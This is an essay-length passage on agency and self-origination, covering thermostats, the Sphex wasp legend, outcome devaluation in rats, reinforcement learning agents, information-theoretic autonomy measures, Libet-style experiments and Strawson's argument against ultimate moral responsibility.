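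The householder has more control over the room than the thermostat does, because she can turn the dial. She controls the temperature through the thermostat, rather as Aristotle's man moves the stone through the staff. Unlike the staff, though, the thermostat makes corrections all night while she is asleep.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) considers whether a thermostat has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its outputs to pursue that goal, and argues that the answers depend on the frame of reference. This is plausible for the goal, which belongs to the thermostat if we look only at the device, and to the householder if we include the person who sets the dial.

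Making the thermostat respond less reliably to its dial wouldn't help. O’Brien imagines a computer that has an 80 per cent chance of suppressing a desire its designer gave it. The designer no longer determines whether the computer acts on the desire in a particular case, but O’Brien doubts that the computer itself exercises control. She seems right, since a thermostat that randomly failed to respond to its dial would only be a worse thermostat. Giving the thermostat more ways to reach its goal would be a more promising improvement.

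### The wasp at the burrow

Behaviour is *flexible* if it reaches the same goal from different starting points and gets past obstacles. In 1890 William James illustrated this by comparing Romeo with iron filings. Filings move straight towards a magnet, but if a card blocks them, they press against it and never go round it. Romeo soon finds a way over a wall built between him and Juliet.

O'Brien holds that intentional agency requires some flexibility. She imagines a bee that senses nectar and keeps trying to fly towards it, however much evidence it has that something impassable is in the way. To be flexible, the bee would have to revise its information about its surroundings and have something like a desire that loses its force when the goal is out of reach. O'Brien contrasts the bee with a cat that is stalking a pigeon, notices a large dog, and retreats to wait in the sun. She adds that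 an agent needs only the *capacity* for flexible behaviour, since people sometimes act compulsively and are still agents when they do.

The standard example of an animal that lacks this capacity is the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, leaves it there while she inspects the inside, then comes out and pulls it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. In the version that Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, this happened forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. Dennett used the story in *Elbow Room* to express a fear about free will, namely that we might be like the wasp and only seem to be in charge of what we do.

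The story is misleading about wasps. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also reported that wasps from another colony of the same species dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. The next day, in a different place, he found wasps that repeated the routine every time. The naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham later tested an American *Sphex*, which also pulled her cricket straight in after they had moved it several times.

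Wooldridge's listed sources included a popular 1931 book that described both Fabre's stubborn wasp and the Peckhams' more adaptable one, but he left out the second wasp. Keijzer found that later experiments, the last of them from 1985, also gave mixed results, and that a wasp sometimes has practical reasons to inspect the burrow again. Philosophers and cognitive scientists nevertheless kept repeating Wooldridge's version for decades.

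Even the wasp in the legend is flexible in one respect, because she finds the cricket wherever the experimenter puts it and brings it back to the entrance. She is rigid only about what she does next. So calling an animal flexible or rigid makes little sense unless we say for which goal and against which obstacles.

### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists have a more careful test, called *outcome devaluation*, of whether an animal is acting for the sake of a goal. A rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because past rewards have established a habit, so that the sight of the lever triggers the pressing. The rat behaves the same way in both cases as long as the food keeps coming. Psychologists therefore make the food worthless to the rat. It should then stop pressing if it was acting for the sake of the food, but carry on if it was acting out of habit.

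Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then used injections that caused illness to give the experimental group an aversion to the food they had worked for and the control group an aversion to the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but gave them no food for it.

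Adams and Dickinson found that the experimental group pressed less, both when the rats had received the two foods on separate days and when the foods had alternated within each session. Further tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

The food had to be withheld in the final test because otherwise the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. Without the food, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now repulsive. The control group shows that having been ill was not enough on its own to make them press less.

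The effect depended on how long the rats had practised. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Devaluing the food made the first group press less, but the second group pressed just as much whether or not the food now repelled them.

But practice doesn't always have this effect. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that actions remained goal-directed even after extensive training in many studies, including a classic one where rats learned two actions that each earned a different food. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that could earn food only while a tone played. They were still pressing for the sake of the food after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, although about 360 can be enough to create a habit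 when rats can earn food throughout a session. The tone led to food only about half the time, and a habit did form when it always led to food. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

This change is harder to find in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people trained for three days kept pressing a key for a snack even after eating their fill of it, but three later studies failed to reproduce the effect of extra training. For *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026), Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues trained 55 people for one day and 52 for three, then made one of the rewards cost them money. The extra training made no difference, and most people in both groups adjusted their behaviour. Those who kept pressing were more likely not to have understood that the reward had changed. Vázquez-Millán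 and colleagues suspect that many people who seemed to act from habit in earlier studies still wanted the snack.

A different kind of test gave a similar result. In three experiments in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, pressing a key at first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People with three days of practice reduced their pressing as much as people with less practice. Some experimenters have found habits by forcing people to respond very quickly, though *Does time pressure reveal habits?* reports different results from two versions of this method.

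A rat that presses a lever out of habit presumably still steers its paw to the lever and tries again if the paw slips, so it guides its movements as Frankfurt requires. But its pressing no longer depends on the value of the result. Bouton reports that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make a habitual action goal-directed again. If agency requires only a capacity for flexibility, as O'Brien thinks, the rat meets that requirement throughout.

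### The same test for two machines

Applying the experiment to two simple machines shows what it detects. Each has learned that pressing lever A is worth 10 and pressing lever B is worth 6, and each always chooses the lever with the higher value. A's reward then becomes worthless, while B's stays the same.

One machine plans, using stored information about which reward each lever produces and how much each reward is worth. Once the stored value of A's reward changes to 0, the machine compares it with B's 6 and chooses B without pressing A again.

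The other machine stores only one number for each lever. The number for A is 10, and nothing in it records which reward made it 10, so news about the reward has no effect. The machine has to press A and receive nothing before the number changes. After each press it moves the stored value part of the way towards the reward it has just received:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

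If the learning rate is 0.1 and the reward is 0, each press leaves A with nine-tenths of its previous value.

| Presses of A since its reward became worthless | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value of A | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 5.9 |

After five presses the value is 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, which is less than 6, so the machine switches to B. With a learning rate of 0.5 it would switch after one press, and with a rate of 0.01 after 51. A quick switch therefore doesn't prove that the machine plans. A better test is which button it chooses before it has pressed A again. A rat that only stored values would also slow down when no food came, but it would slow down by the same amount whichever food had made it ill.

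*Predictive representations* (2024) describes an account in which animals use both methods and rely on whichever is more reliable at the time. Stored values are unreliable at first because learning them takes many trials, so a rat plans. After long training the stored values are accurate, while planning remains error-prone, so the rat relies on the values. This would explain the difference between Adams's two groups. Longer training had a similar effect on the simulated agents in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*. These agents learned to leave a maze by the exit with the larger reward, then had to switch when that reward disappeared.

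Passing the test doesn't prove that an animal or a machine plans. A third machine might store a prediction, called a *successor representation*, of which rewards will eventually follow each lever, and multiply it by the current value of those rewards. It would abandon A as quickly as the planner does. But suppose A opens a door to a corridor with food at the end, and someone moves the food to the corridor behind B's door. A planner that had seen the new arrangement could work out that it should press B. The third machine's predictions would be out of date until it had gone through the doors again. *Predictive representations* points out that the earlier experiments changed only the value of rewards, so they can't distinguish these two methods. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) urges similar caution about devaluation tests on language models, because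 there are many ways to solve a simple task.

A machine can be only so flexible without some knowledge of what its actions lead to. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The machine that stores one number per lever can work without such a model only because its task is so limited.

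### Butlin on learning and agency

The machine that stores values uses a simple form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Computer scientists routinely call such systems agents, and Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that they are right to.

Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behaviour under the control of thought, and that learning has to establish this control. When a bird learns to eat red pellets, for example, learning connects a state of its visual system to pecking because that state occurs when red pellets are in view. The theory excludes thermostats, which respond to the cold because somebody built them that way, and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer.

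Dennett objected in 1991 that it isn't clear why the connection has to come from learning rather than from evolution or design. Butlin sets this objection aside and argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to satisfy. AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learned to produce the label "panda" in response to an internal pattern that occurs when it receives pictures of pandas. It meets Dretske's conditions but doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

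According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks *instrumental* behaviour, meaning outputs that a system produces because they contribute to its success over a series of interactions. During training, AlexNet received the correct label after each picture, and its answer had no effect on which picture came next. In contrast, a system learning to play a video game has only the score to learn from, and its moves affect what it encounters next. It may therefore have to make a move that earns no points now to reach a position where it can score later.

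A method called Q-learning makes this possible. The system keeps an estimate, Q, of how much total reward will follow from each action in each situation. After every action it adjusts the estimate in proportion to this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward it has just received and Q(s, a) is its old estimate for the action it took. Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The rule for the two levers is the same except that nothing follows a press, so the middle term disappears.

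Suppose one move earns 1 point and ends the game, while another earns nothing but leads to a position where the next move earns 10 and ends the game. If γ is 0.9, the estimate for the move that scores immediately settles at 1, and the estimate for the other at 0.9 × 10, or 9. The system then makes the move that earns nothing, because of where it leads. Butlin thinks this is enough for minimal agency.

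But a Q-learning system may fail the devaluation test. It chooses actions because they led to reward in the past, so, like the rats with 500 rewarded presses, it will keep choosing them for a while after the reward has become worthless. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, responds by distinguishing forms of agency. Reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, while those that search ahead using a model of their environment can do what we may reasonably call acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) is stricter and treats the ability to model the outcomes of alternative actions as essential to agency itself.

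Butlin's more lenient position fits the weak reading better. A person who drives her usual route home without thinking about it is still the one driving. But it matters whether the system can still learn. *Discovering Agents* treats agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when its consequences change, like a mouse that takes account of how icy the floor is on the way to some cheese. The machine with the levers adapts after five presses. If its engineers had switched off its learning after training, it would press A for ever and be as rigid as the wasp in the legend.

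Butlin holds that a system gets its goals from its history of learning or selection, so the machine would still have a goal but would be failing to achieve it. Suppose a programmer happens to type in exactly the numbers that another machine acquired through months of play. The two machines would make the same moves in every game and get past the same obstacles, but on Butlin's account only the one that learned the numbers would be an agent. History may well matter to whether an aim is really the machine's own, or to whether anyone should hold it responsible. But it is hard to see why history should matter to which machine controls its moves, and no experiment on the machines' present behaviour could reveal the difference.

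## Measuring how much of a behaviour comes from within

Experiments on a machine's present behaviour can show how much that behaviour depends on the machine's own state and how much on its surroundings, though they can't reveal the machine's history. The simplest method is to keep the surroundings constant. If an animal keeps doing different things while nothing around it changes, the differences must come from inside it. They may be random noise, so an experimenter also has to look for a pattern in them.

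### Flies in a white drum

Maye, Hsieh and colleagues measured this in fruit flies (*Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, 2007). They glued each fly to a small copper hook and held it in the middle of an evenly lit drum. The fly could beat its wings but couldn't go anywhere, and a meter measured the force with which it tried to turn. For one group of 13 flies the drum was plain white, so nothing a fly did changed what it saw. Two other groups could rotate a patterned drum by trying to turn.

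Each fly flew for half an hour, and the flies in the white drum kept making sudden turns although they had nothing to react to. If brains only convert stimuli into movements, these turns are errors and should come at random. Maye and colleagues therefore compared the intervals between turns with those that several kinds of random process would produce.

In the simplest kind of random process, a turn is equally likely at every moment, like a click of a Geiger counter. The flies had too many long gaps between turns for that. In the second kind, the likelihood of a turn also drifts at random, as it might if unnoticed disturbances sometimes made a fly more restless. This produces long gaps, but shuffling them doesn't significantly change the pattern, whereas shuffling the flies' gaps did, so their order mattered. The third kind is a chain of random processes in which each one sets the rate of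 the next, which gives the sequence a sort of memory. Even the version that came closest had weaker long-range correlations than the flies did.

Maye and colleagues then used part of each fly's record to forecast the rest. The forecasts improved when the model allowed for *nonlinear* relations, in which effects are not proportional to their causes. They concluded that the fly's brain contains an "initiator", a largely deterministic process so sensitive to its starting conditions that nobody can predict exactly what the fly will do next. Noise contributes to the turns but can't be their only source. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* also describes the flies' behaviour without stimuli as low in randomness.

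Maye and colleagues say the initiator refutes "behavioral determinism", by which they seem to mean the idea that one could predict an animal's behaviour from its surroundings. But the initiator could work the same way if the past and the laws of nature fixed a single future. The experiment therefore supports Steward's belief that flies move themselves, but not her belief that their future is open.

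The pattern of the fly's turns is good evidence of endogenous activity but weaker evidence that the fly controls them, because a dripping tap can also be unstable and hard to predict without controlling anything. Maye and colleagues suggest that evolution has shaped the variability. A male house fly has more trouble catching a female if he can't predict her turns, and many short gaps between turns mixed with a few very long ones make a search efficient when food is scattered. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither, because a fly on a hook has no pursuer and no food to find.

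### The second before a movement

People, unlike flies, can report when they decided to move. In the early 1980s the physiologist Benjamin Libet asked people to move a hand whenever they felt like it while watching a dot circle a clock face. Afterwards they reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge. Libet also recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of electrical activity, measured at the scalp, that precedes voluntary movements. According to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, it began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge. Many people concluded that the brain starts a movement before the person decides to make it, although Libet thought the person could still consciously veto it.

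This conclusion threatens self-origination only if an action has to start with a conscious decision. On the weak reading, unconscious activity in a woman's brain may be part of how she controls her hand. *The performance of mind* also points out that Libet's participants had consciously decided to move before the potential began, though they became aware of the exact moment only afterwards.

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) doubted that the build-up was a preparation for movement at all. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, they propose that brain activity feeds a running total, and that the hand moves when the total crosses a threshold. From one moment to the next, the total changes roughly like this:

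change in total = constant push − leak × total + random fluctuation

The push from the instruction to move sooner or later brings the total close to the threshold, and the leak stops the total from growing indefinitely. The moment of crossing therefore depends mostly on the random fluctuations.

Average recordings of brain activity can show a steady build-up before a movement even if the brain isn't preparing a particular movement. Experimenters line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average the seconds before it. If someone averaged a river's water level over the hours before each flood, the average would also climb steadily, because every recording ends in a flood. This would happen even if the river was always rising and falling and most rises didn't lead to a flood.

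Schurger and his colleagues repeated Libet's task and chose their model's settings to match how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model also closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. On their account, the brain commits to moving only when the total crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is roughly when their participants reported the urge to move.

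Schurger and colleagues tested the model further by interrupting people with a click at unpredictable times and asking them to press a button at once. If activity is always drifting up and down, some clicks should come when it is already near the threshold, and people should respond to those clicks quickly. They found that the fastest responses did follow a slow build-up that began well before the click. Because people couldn't predict the click, the build-up couldn't have been preparation for it.

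If the model is correct, the timing of the hand's movement is largely due to chance. That doesn't make the movement an accident like the movements of Hobart's springing legs, because the participant had agreed to move at some arbitrary moment. She had no reason to prefer one moment to another, just as a shopper has no reason to prefer one of two identical tins.

*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared pointless choices with important ones. The researchers showed people the names of two charities and asked them to press a left or right key as soon as they had decided. In some rounds, the chosen charity would receive $1,000. In others, both charities would receive $500 whichever key the person pressed. People picked the charity they had earlier rated higher 91 per cent of the time when the choice mattered, compared with 52 per cent when it didn't.

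Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before the pointless choices but no reliable sign of one before the important choices, although the hand movements were the same. People took more than twice as long over the important choices, which might have hidden the potential, but the result was the same when Maoz and colleagues compared the quicker important choices with the slower pointless ones. Still, 5 of the 18 participants showed a significant build-up before important choices, and Maoz and colleagues allow that the potential may be much weaker there rather than absent.

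These results fit Schurger's model if noise drives pointless choices and the value of the options drives important ones. They also make it risky to draw conclusions about important decisions from Libet's timings. But they don't show that important decisions begin consciously, and Maoz and colleagues expect other brain activity to precede such decisions.

*Action fluency and conscious intention* describes a definition of voluntary action with four features: the agent is conscious of the action, the action is spontaneous or innovative, nothing outside immediately triggers it, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. Libet's task has no outside trigger, but it also leaves people almost no reason to move at one moment rather than another. It is therefore a poor model of most of what people do, even though it seems to isolate what comes from within.

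*Probing for intentions* says that the significance of the readiness potential and its role in starting actions remain contested, and concludes that its early part does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. *Distinct motor preparatory signals correlate with coarse vs fine control* links different signals to coarse and fine control over the timing of an action, which suggests that a model with a single noisy total may be too simple.

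### Counting bits

Keeping the surroundings constant shows what a system does when left to itself. But most behaviour depends on the system and its surroundings together, and we can use information theory to measure the contribution of each. Uncertainty is measured in *bits*, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The *mutual information* between two things is how much learning one reduces our uncertainty about the other. *Conditional* mutual information is how much learning one reduces our uncertainty about the other when we already know some third thing.

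Nils Bertschinger and colleagues used this to define a measure of autonomy in *Autonomy* (2008). Let S be the system's present state, S′ its next state and E the present signal from its environment. In its simplest form, the measure is

I(S′; S | E)

The quantity I(S′; S | E) measures how much knowing a system's present state reduces our uncertainty about its next state once we know the environment's state. Its counterpart, I(S′; E | S), measures responsiveness, or how much knowing the environment's state reduces our uncertainty about the system's next state once we know its present one. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) calls this second quantity transfer entropy.

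The first measure has to take the environment into account. For example, when a mirror faces a lamp that blinks regularly, the mirror's present image predicts its next one perfectly, but only because the lamp is regular. Once we know what the lamp is doing, knowing the present image doesn't improve the prediction.

The table gives both measures for five simple two-state devices. The signals from the environment are equally likely and independent of the device, and each device is equally likely to start in either state.

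| Device | What its next state will be | Bits from its own state | Bits from the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | A copy of the signal | 0 | 1 |
| Clock | Tock after tick, tick after tock | 1 | 0 |
| Coin | Heads or tails at random | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or device | Changed if the signal is 1, unchanged if it is 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Thermostat with a neutral band | On if cold, off if hot, unchanged if neutral | 0.33 | 0.92 |

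The thermostat's scores need some explanation. If the signal is "cold" or "hot", it settles whether the heating will be on, so the thermostat's present state adds nothing. If the signal is "neutral", the heating stays as it is, and we have to know the present state to predict the next one. That is worth 1 bit, but it happens only a third of the time, which gives 0.33. For the other score, suppose the heating is on. It will stay on if the signal is "cold" or "neutral" and go off if the signal is "hot", so the probabilities are two-thirds and one-third. The uncertainty is then

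−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.92

and learning the signal removes all of it. The calculation is the same if the heating is off.

The exclusive-or device works like a lamp with a single button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. To tell whether the lamp is now on, we need to know both whether it was on before and whether someone pressed the button. The lamp scores 1 on both measures, even though its next state contains only 1 bit of uncertainty. The scores are therefore not shares of a total, and we can't add them up and conclude that half of the lamp's behaviour comes from within.

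The coin is as unpredictable as anything in the table, but its own state scores 0 because it makes no difference to what comes next. Randomness doesn't make the coin the origin of its behaviour, just as it doesn't make an uncaused volition the agent's own.

The clock gets the highest possible score for its own state, although it failed even the weakest reading of self-origination. Any system whose past affects its future scores above zero on this measure, and Bertschinger (2009), in a short summary also called *Autonomy*, notes that the measure is closely related to memory. A system that regulates its behaviour would need a score above zero in both columns, but such scores don't show that a system regulates its behaviour, because the lamp has them too and regulates nothing.

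Neither score shows whether a system has a goal. If an electrician wired the thermostat backwards, so that it turned the heating on when the room was hot and off when it was cold, its scores would still be 0.33 and 0.92, because the measures depend only on how well one state predicts another and not on what the states do.

### How much history to count

The full measure in *Autonomy* takes account of the environment's past signals as well as its present one. This lowers the thermostat's score, because its apparent contribution was a memory of an earlier signal. If the last signal was "neutral" but the one before it was "cold", we know the heating is on without looking at the thermostat. We learn something new from its present state only if every signal we know about was "neutral". The chance of that is 1 in 9 for two signals and 1 in 27 for three, so the score falls from 0.33 to 0.11 and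 then to 0.04.

The clock and the lamp keep their scores however many signals we know, but only because the signals don't reveal how the devices started. If we also knew that, the scores of all the deterministic devices would fall to 0. A device that tossed a coin and acted on the result for an hour would still have a positive score during that hour, even though its only contribution would be the stored result of a random toss.

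The puzzle about the woman and the taxi arises again when we try to measure self-origination. If we include enough of her past, her present state may not improve our predictions of what she does, but that wouldn't show that she had no part in it. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, asks whether a system's memory of its environment should count towards its autonomy. On the weak reading it should count, because an agent that uses what it remembers is controlling its behaviour, wherever the memory came from.

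Measurement is also difficult when a system affects its environment. Suppose a screen always displays what the clock is doing, and we treat the screen as the clock's environment. Once we know what is on the screen, we learn nothing new by looking at the clock, so the clock scores 0 even though it controls the screen. *Autonomy* recommends ignoring the environment when the system fully controls it. When each influences the other, we can't tell from observation alone which of them produced a correlation. We could find out by intervening, for example by moving the clock's hands and seeing whether the screen changes.

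We also need to know where the system ends. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) propose to find the boundary by adding parts of the environment to the system and seeing how the scores change. They show that autonomy can never fall as the system grows, so a spider and a wall clock, counted as one system, would be at least as autonomous as the spider alone. But they also look for a drop in the information that flows in from outside. Adding the clock to the spider wouldn't reduce that flow, because the clock's state doesn't help predict the spider's, whereas adding the spider's nervous system to its legs would reduce it.

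### Following a single action back

The measures above average over everything a system does, but self-origination is supposed to be a property of particular actions. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) developed a method for analysing one action at a time. The work, which came partly from Larissa Albantakis's group, used simulated agents small enough to analyse completely.

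Each agent had up to two sensors, two motors and four inner nodes, each either on or off. It had to move left or right to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Juel and colleagues let 50 separate populations evolve for 30,000 generations in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents had two sensors and an easy task. In the second, they had the same task but only one sensor. In the third, they had two sensors and a harder task with more block sizes.

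For each movement, Juel and colleagues worked out which nodes had caused the motors' state. They compared what that state implied about the nodes one step earlier with the other states those nodes could have been in. They then looked for the causes of those causes, going back up to 15 steps or until only sensors remained.

The agents with one sensor relied more on their inner nodes than agents with two sensors doing the easy task. They had to make up for the missing sensor by remembering what they had already detected. The harder task didn't increase the inner nodes' share, but causal chains lasted longer inside the agent in both difficult conditions. Only 11 of the 50 populations with one sensor learned to succeed at least 80 per cent of the time, so the main results for that condition come from those 11.

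The method can also distinguish between two movements that look the same. One agent moved right at two different times, and its first sensor being off helped cause the second movement but not the first. An average over all its behaviour would have hidden this difference.

However, the inner nodes' share depends on how far back the causes are traced. The nodes' states result partly from what the sensors detected earlier, and evolution produced the connections between the nodes. Juel and colleagues also leave open whether a cause of a cause is always a cause of the final effect, and they decided in advance which nodes belonged to the agent. Their method shows how much of an action's recent history runs through the agent's inner states, which is what the weak reading requires, but it can't show that the action began there in the strict sense.

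Albantakis later compared many such measures in 97 simulated agents that had learned to follow a path. In some conditions the signs for "left" and "right" changed meaning between trials, so the agents had to work out and remember which was which. The measure from 2008, calculated from the agents' observed behaviour, was about 1 bit in those conditions and close to 0 when the meanings were fixed. It hardly varied among agents with the same task, even though their inner wiring differed considerably.

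The version based on interventions did vary among agents with the same task. Albantakis concluded that the observed version seems to reflect what the task demands rather than how a particular agent works. The share of an agent's movements that its inner nodes caused didn't correlate with any of the other measures of autonomy, so how much of a behaviour comes from within may not be a single quantity.

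### Changing what an action leads to

None of these measures would distinguish the ordinary thermostat from the one wired backwards. *Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, proposes a causal test that looks for goals directly. In its example of a mouse on an icy floor, the paper distinguishes what happens on one occasion, such as the mouse going left and finding cheese, from the rules behind it. These rules include how often the mouse slips, where the cheese usually is, and how the mouse chooses its direction. The test is to change one of the first two rules and see whether the third changes in response.

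To find out what a mouse is aiming at when it seeks cheese, we prevent the cheese from having any further effects. If the mouse still adapts when the cheese moves, the cheese is a goal in itself, not just a means to something else. A similar experiment makes a rat's food repulsive to see whether the rat stops pressing the lever that delivers it.

We can apply this test to the thermostat by connecting it to a cooler instead of a heater. It will keep switching the cooler on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so it fails. The householder would soon notice and change the wiring, so the householder and the thermostat together would pass. This seems right, and the test doesn't require looking inside the thermostat.

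The test makes demanding assumptions. Someone must already have divided the situation into suitable variables, and it must be possible to change one rule without directly changing the others. The system also needs an opportunity to learn about the change. A mouse that doesn't know about the ice will set off as usual, but this doesn't show that it has no goal. If we allow unlimited time, however, a species of plant might pass because natural selection would eventually adapt it to the new conditions. The result therefore depends on whether we are testing an individual, a lineage or a machine together with its engineers.

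In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues argue that choices like these are unavoidable, because each of the four properties they looked for in a thermostat depends on a frame of reference. To say where an agent ends, we have to choose which variables belong to it, and to say that it is the source of its actions, we have to choose which variables can count as causes. Goals need a further choice, because we can describe anything as pursuing some goal, even a rock as pursuing the goal of staying where it is. To say that a system adapts, we need a standard for what would count as not adapting.

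The coin in the table shows how much the choice of variables can affect the score. Suppose the coin is an electronic display that works through a long, jumbled list of heads and tails. An observer who sees only the display will give the device's own state a score of 0. An observer who opens the case and finds the device's place in the list can predict the next result perfectly, and so will give it a score of one bit. The scores differ because the second observer counts the place in the list as part of the device's state.

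Abel and colleagues have to assume that the four properties are essential to agency and that no frame is objectively the correct one. The second assumption is more controversial. Jaeger, for example, would say that a living cell draws its own boundary by producing its own parts. Even if he is wrong, dependence on a frame doesn't make agency a matter of opinion. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but it has a correct value once we choose the platform as the frame.

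### A model with two sets of laws

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) object to approaches that identify agents from the outside, including Kenton's, arguing that predicting what a system does is different from explaining how it starts an action. The objection is only partly fair to Kenton and colleagues, whose test involves intervening as well as predicting. But a system could pass their test without our knowing anything about what happens inside it.

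Ohmura and colleagues want a model in which the agent itself starts the action without violating any physical law. They describe a system on two levels. The lower level consists of physical quantities such as neural activity and connection strength. The higher level consists of the functions that networks of neurons compute, which can't change unless something on the lower level changes. If this dependence were the only relation between the levels, the higher level would have no influence of its own, because everything it did would follow from the lower level.

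They therefore add a sequence of symbols that specifies how the functions should fit together. For example, suppose X doubles a number and Y adds 3. If the system starts with 1, applying Y and then X gives 8, while X and then Y gives 5. If the sequence requires both orders to give the same result, the error is 3. The lower level then adjusts its connections to reduce the error, perhaps until Y adds 0 and both orders give 2.

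The sequence changes over time according to a law of its own. Each change gives the lower level a different equation to satisfy, which creates a new error and starts the lower level moving again. Ohmura and colleagues identify this higher-level law with the "I" that initiates an action. Because the higher level acts on the lower one by setting what it has to achieve, they think the model captures what is right about agent causation while relying only on ordinary feedback.

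This assumes that the sequence can change independently of the lower level. In the mathematics it can, because Ohmura and colleagues don't count the sequence among the lower-level quantities. But any real brain or machine would have to store the sequence in something physical, such as memory cells. If we counted those cells as part of the lower level, a single set of physical laws might describe everything. Abel and colleagues could reasonably say that the independence of the "I" depends on the frame.

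The structure also seems too easy to build. A heating system with a timer changes its target temperature at set hours, however warm the room is, and a feedback mechanism then brings the room closer to the target. The system lacks the equations between functions that Ohmura and colleagues require, but it is hard to see why adding them would make it an agent. They acknowledge that it isn't yet clear how a system with this structure could arrive at *meaningful* goals, or how anyone could intervene on the sequence in a real brain to test the model.

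The higher law also does not have to be free of earlier causes. Ohmura and colleagues say it responds to experience, and they call their position "agent determinism", so their model could satisfy the weak reading but not the strict one. Even if an engineer had written the higher law, including every goal it would ever set, the machine would still contain what they call the initiator of its actions.

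## Agents whose aims were given to them

People don't choose their starting points. A woman hailing a taxi did not choose her parents, her temperament or the city where she grew up. If her actions can still start with her, the fact that an engineer wrote all of a machine's goals is not enough to show that the machine's actions can't start with the machine.

### Having to make oneself

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that nobody is the origin of her actions in the way that true moral responsibility requires. What he calls the Basic Argument runs roughly as follows:

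1. When someone acts for a reason, she does what she does because of how she is mentally, including what she wants and values.
2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for how she is, at least in some mental respects.
3. To be truly responsible for how she is, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making herself so.
4. She could have made that choice only in the light of preferences or values that she already had.
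5. To be truly responsible for the choice, she must have chosen those preferences too, in the light of still earlier ones, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what she does.

Strawson uses *true* responsibility to mean the kind that would make it at least intelligible to say that someone deserves eternal torment in hell. One doesn't have to believe in hell to understand the idea. His argument doesn't depend on determinism either, because a person whose character is partly due to chance didn't choose that part.

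Strawson accepts that people can change themselves. A man with a bad temper may take a course and become calmer, but he signed up for it and kept going because of how he already was. In *The Bounds of Freedom*, Strawson says that the series of choices would need a starting point, an act of "ultimate self-origination", and that such an act is impossible.

Strawson reports that in fifteen years only two of the students he discussed the argument with rejected it. Yet accepting it makes little difference to how choosing feels. He describes someone who reaches a shop at closing time, meaning to spend her last ten pounds on a cake, and finds a person outside collecting for Oxfam. What she does next seems entirely up to her, whatever she thinks of the argument. Strawson believes that our belief in true responsibility comes from such experiences, but that it is false.

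Compatibilists reject step 2. They hold that a person can be responsible for an act, however she came to be the way she is, as long as the act didn't result from something like a threat or a compulsion. Strawson replies that punishing her would ultimately be no more just than punishing her for the colour of her hair. He says many compatibilists happily admit that nobody has true responsibility in his sense and see no point in discussing it. He discusses it because he thinks it is what most people mean by moral responsibility.

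Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson’s Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, doubts that most people hold such a demanding view of moral responsibility. He imagines two people who pass a beggar. One, who had a good upbringing, stops to help. The other, who had a bad one, walks on, though he would have stopped if he had been raised as she was. We praise the helper even though she was lucky in her upbringing.

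We also tend to think that people deserve credit only for what they control, which seems to support Strawson. Hartman answers that someone can control an act without controlling everything it depends on, such as the sun. He suspects that step 2 appeals to us because we generalise from cases like Susan Wolf's JoJo, whose father, a sadistic dictator, raised him to be just as cruel. But JoJo's upbringing damaged his ability to understand moral reasons, whereas an ordinary upbringing gives people that ability. Like Mele, Hartman thinks that responsibility can begin with a child's first small choices, which don't require her to have created herself from nothing.

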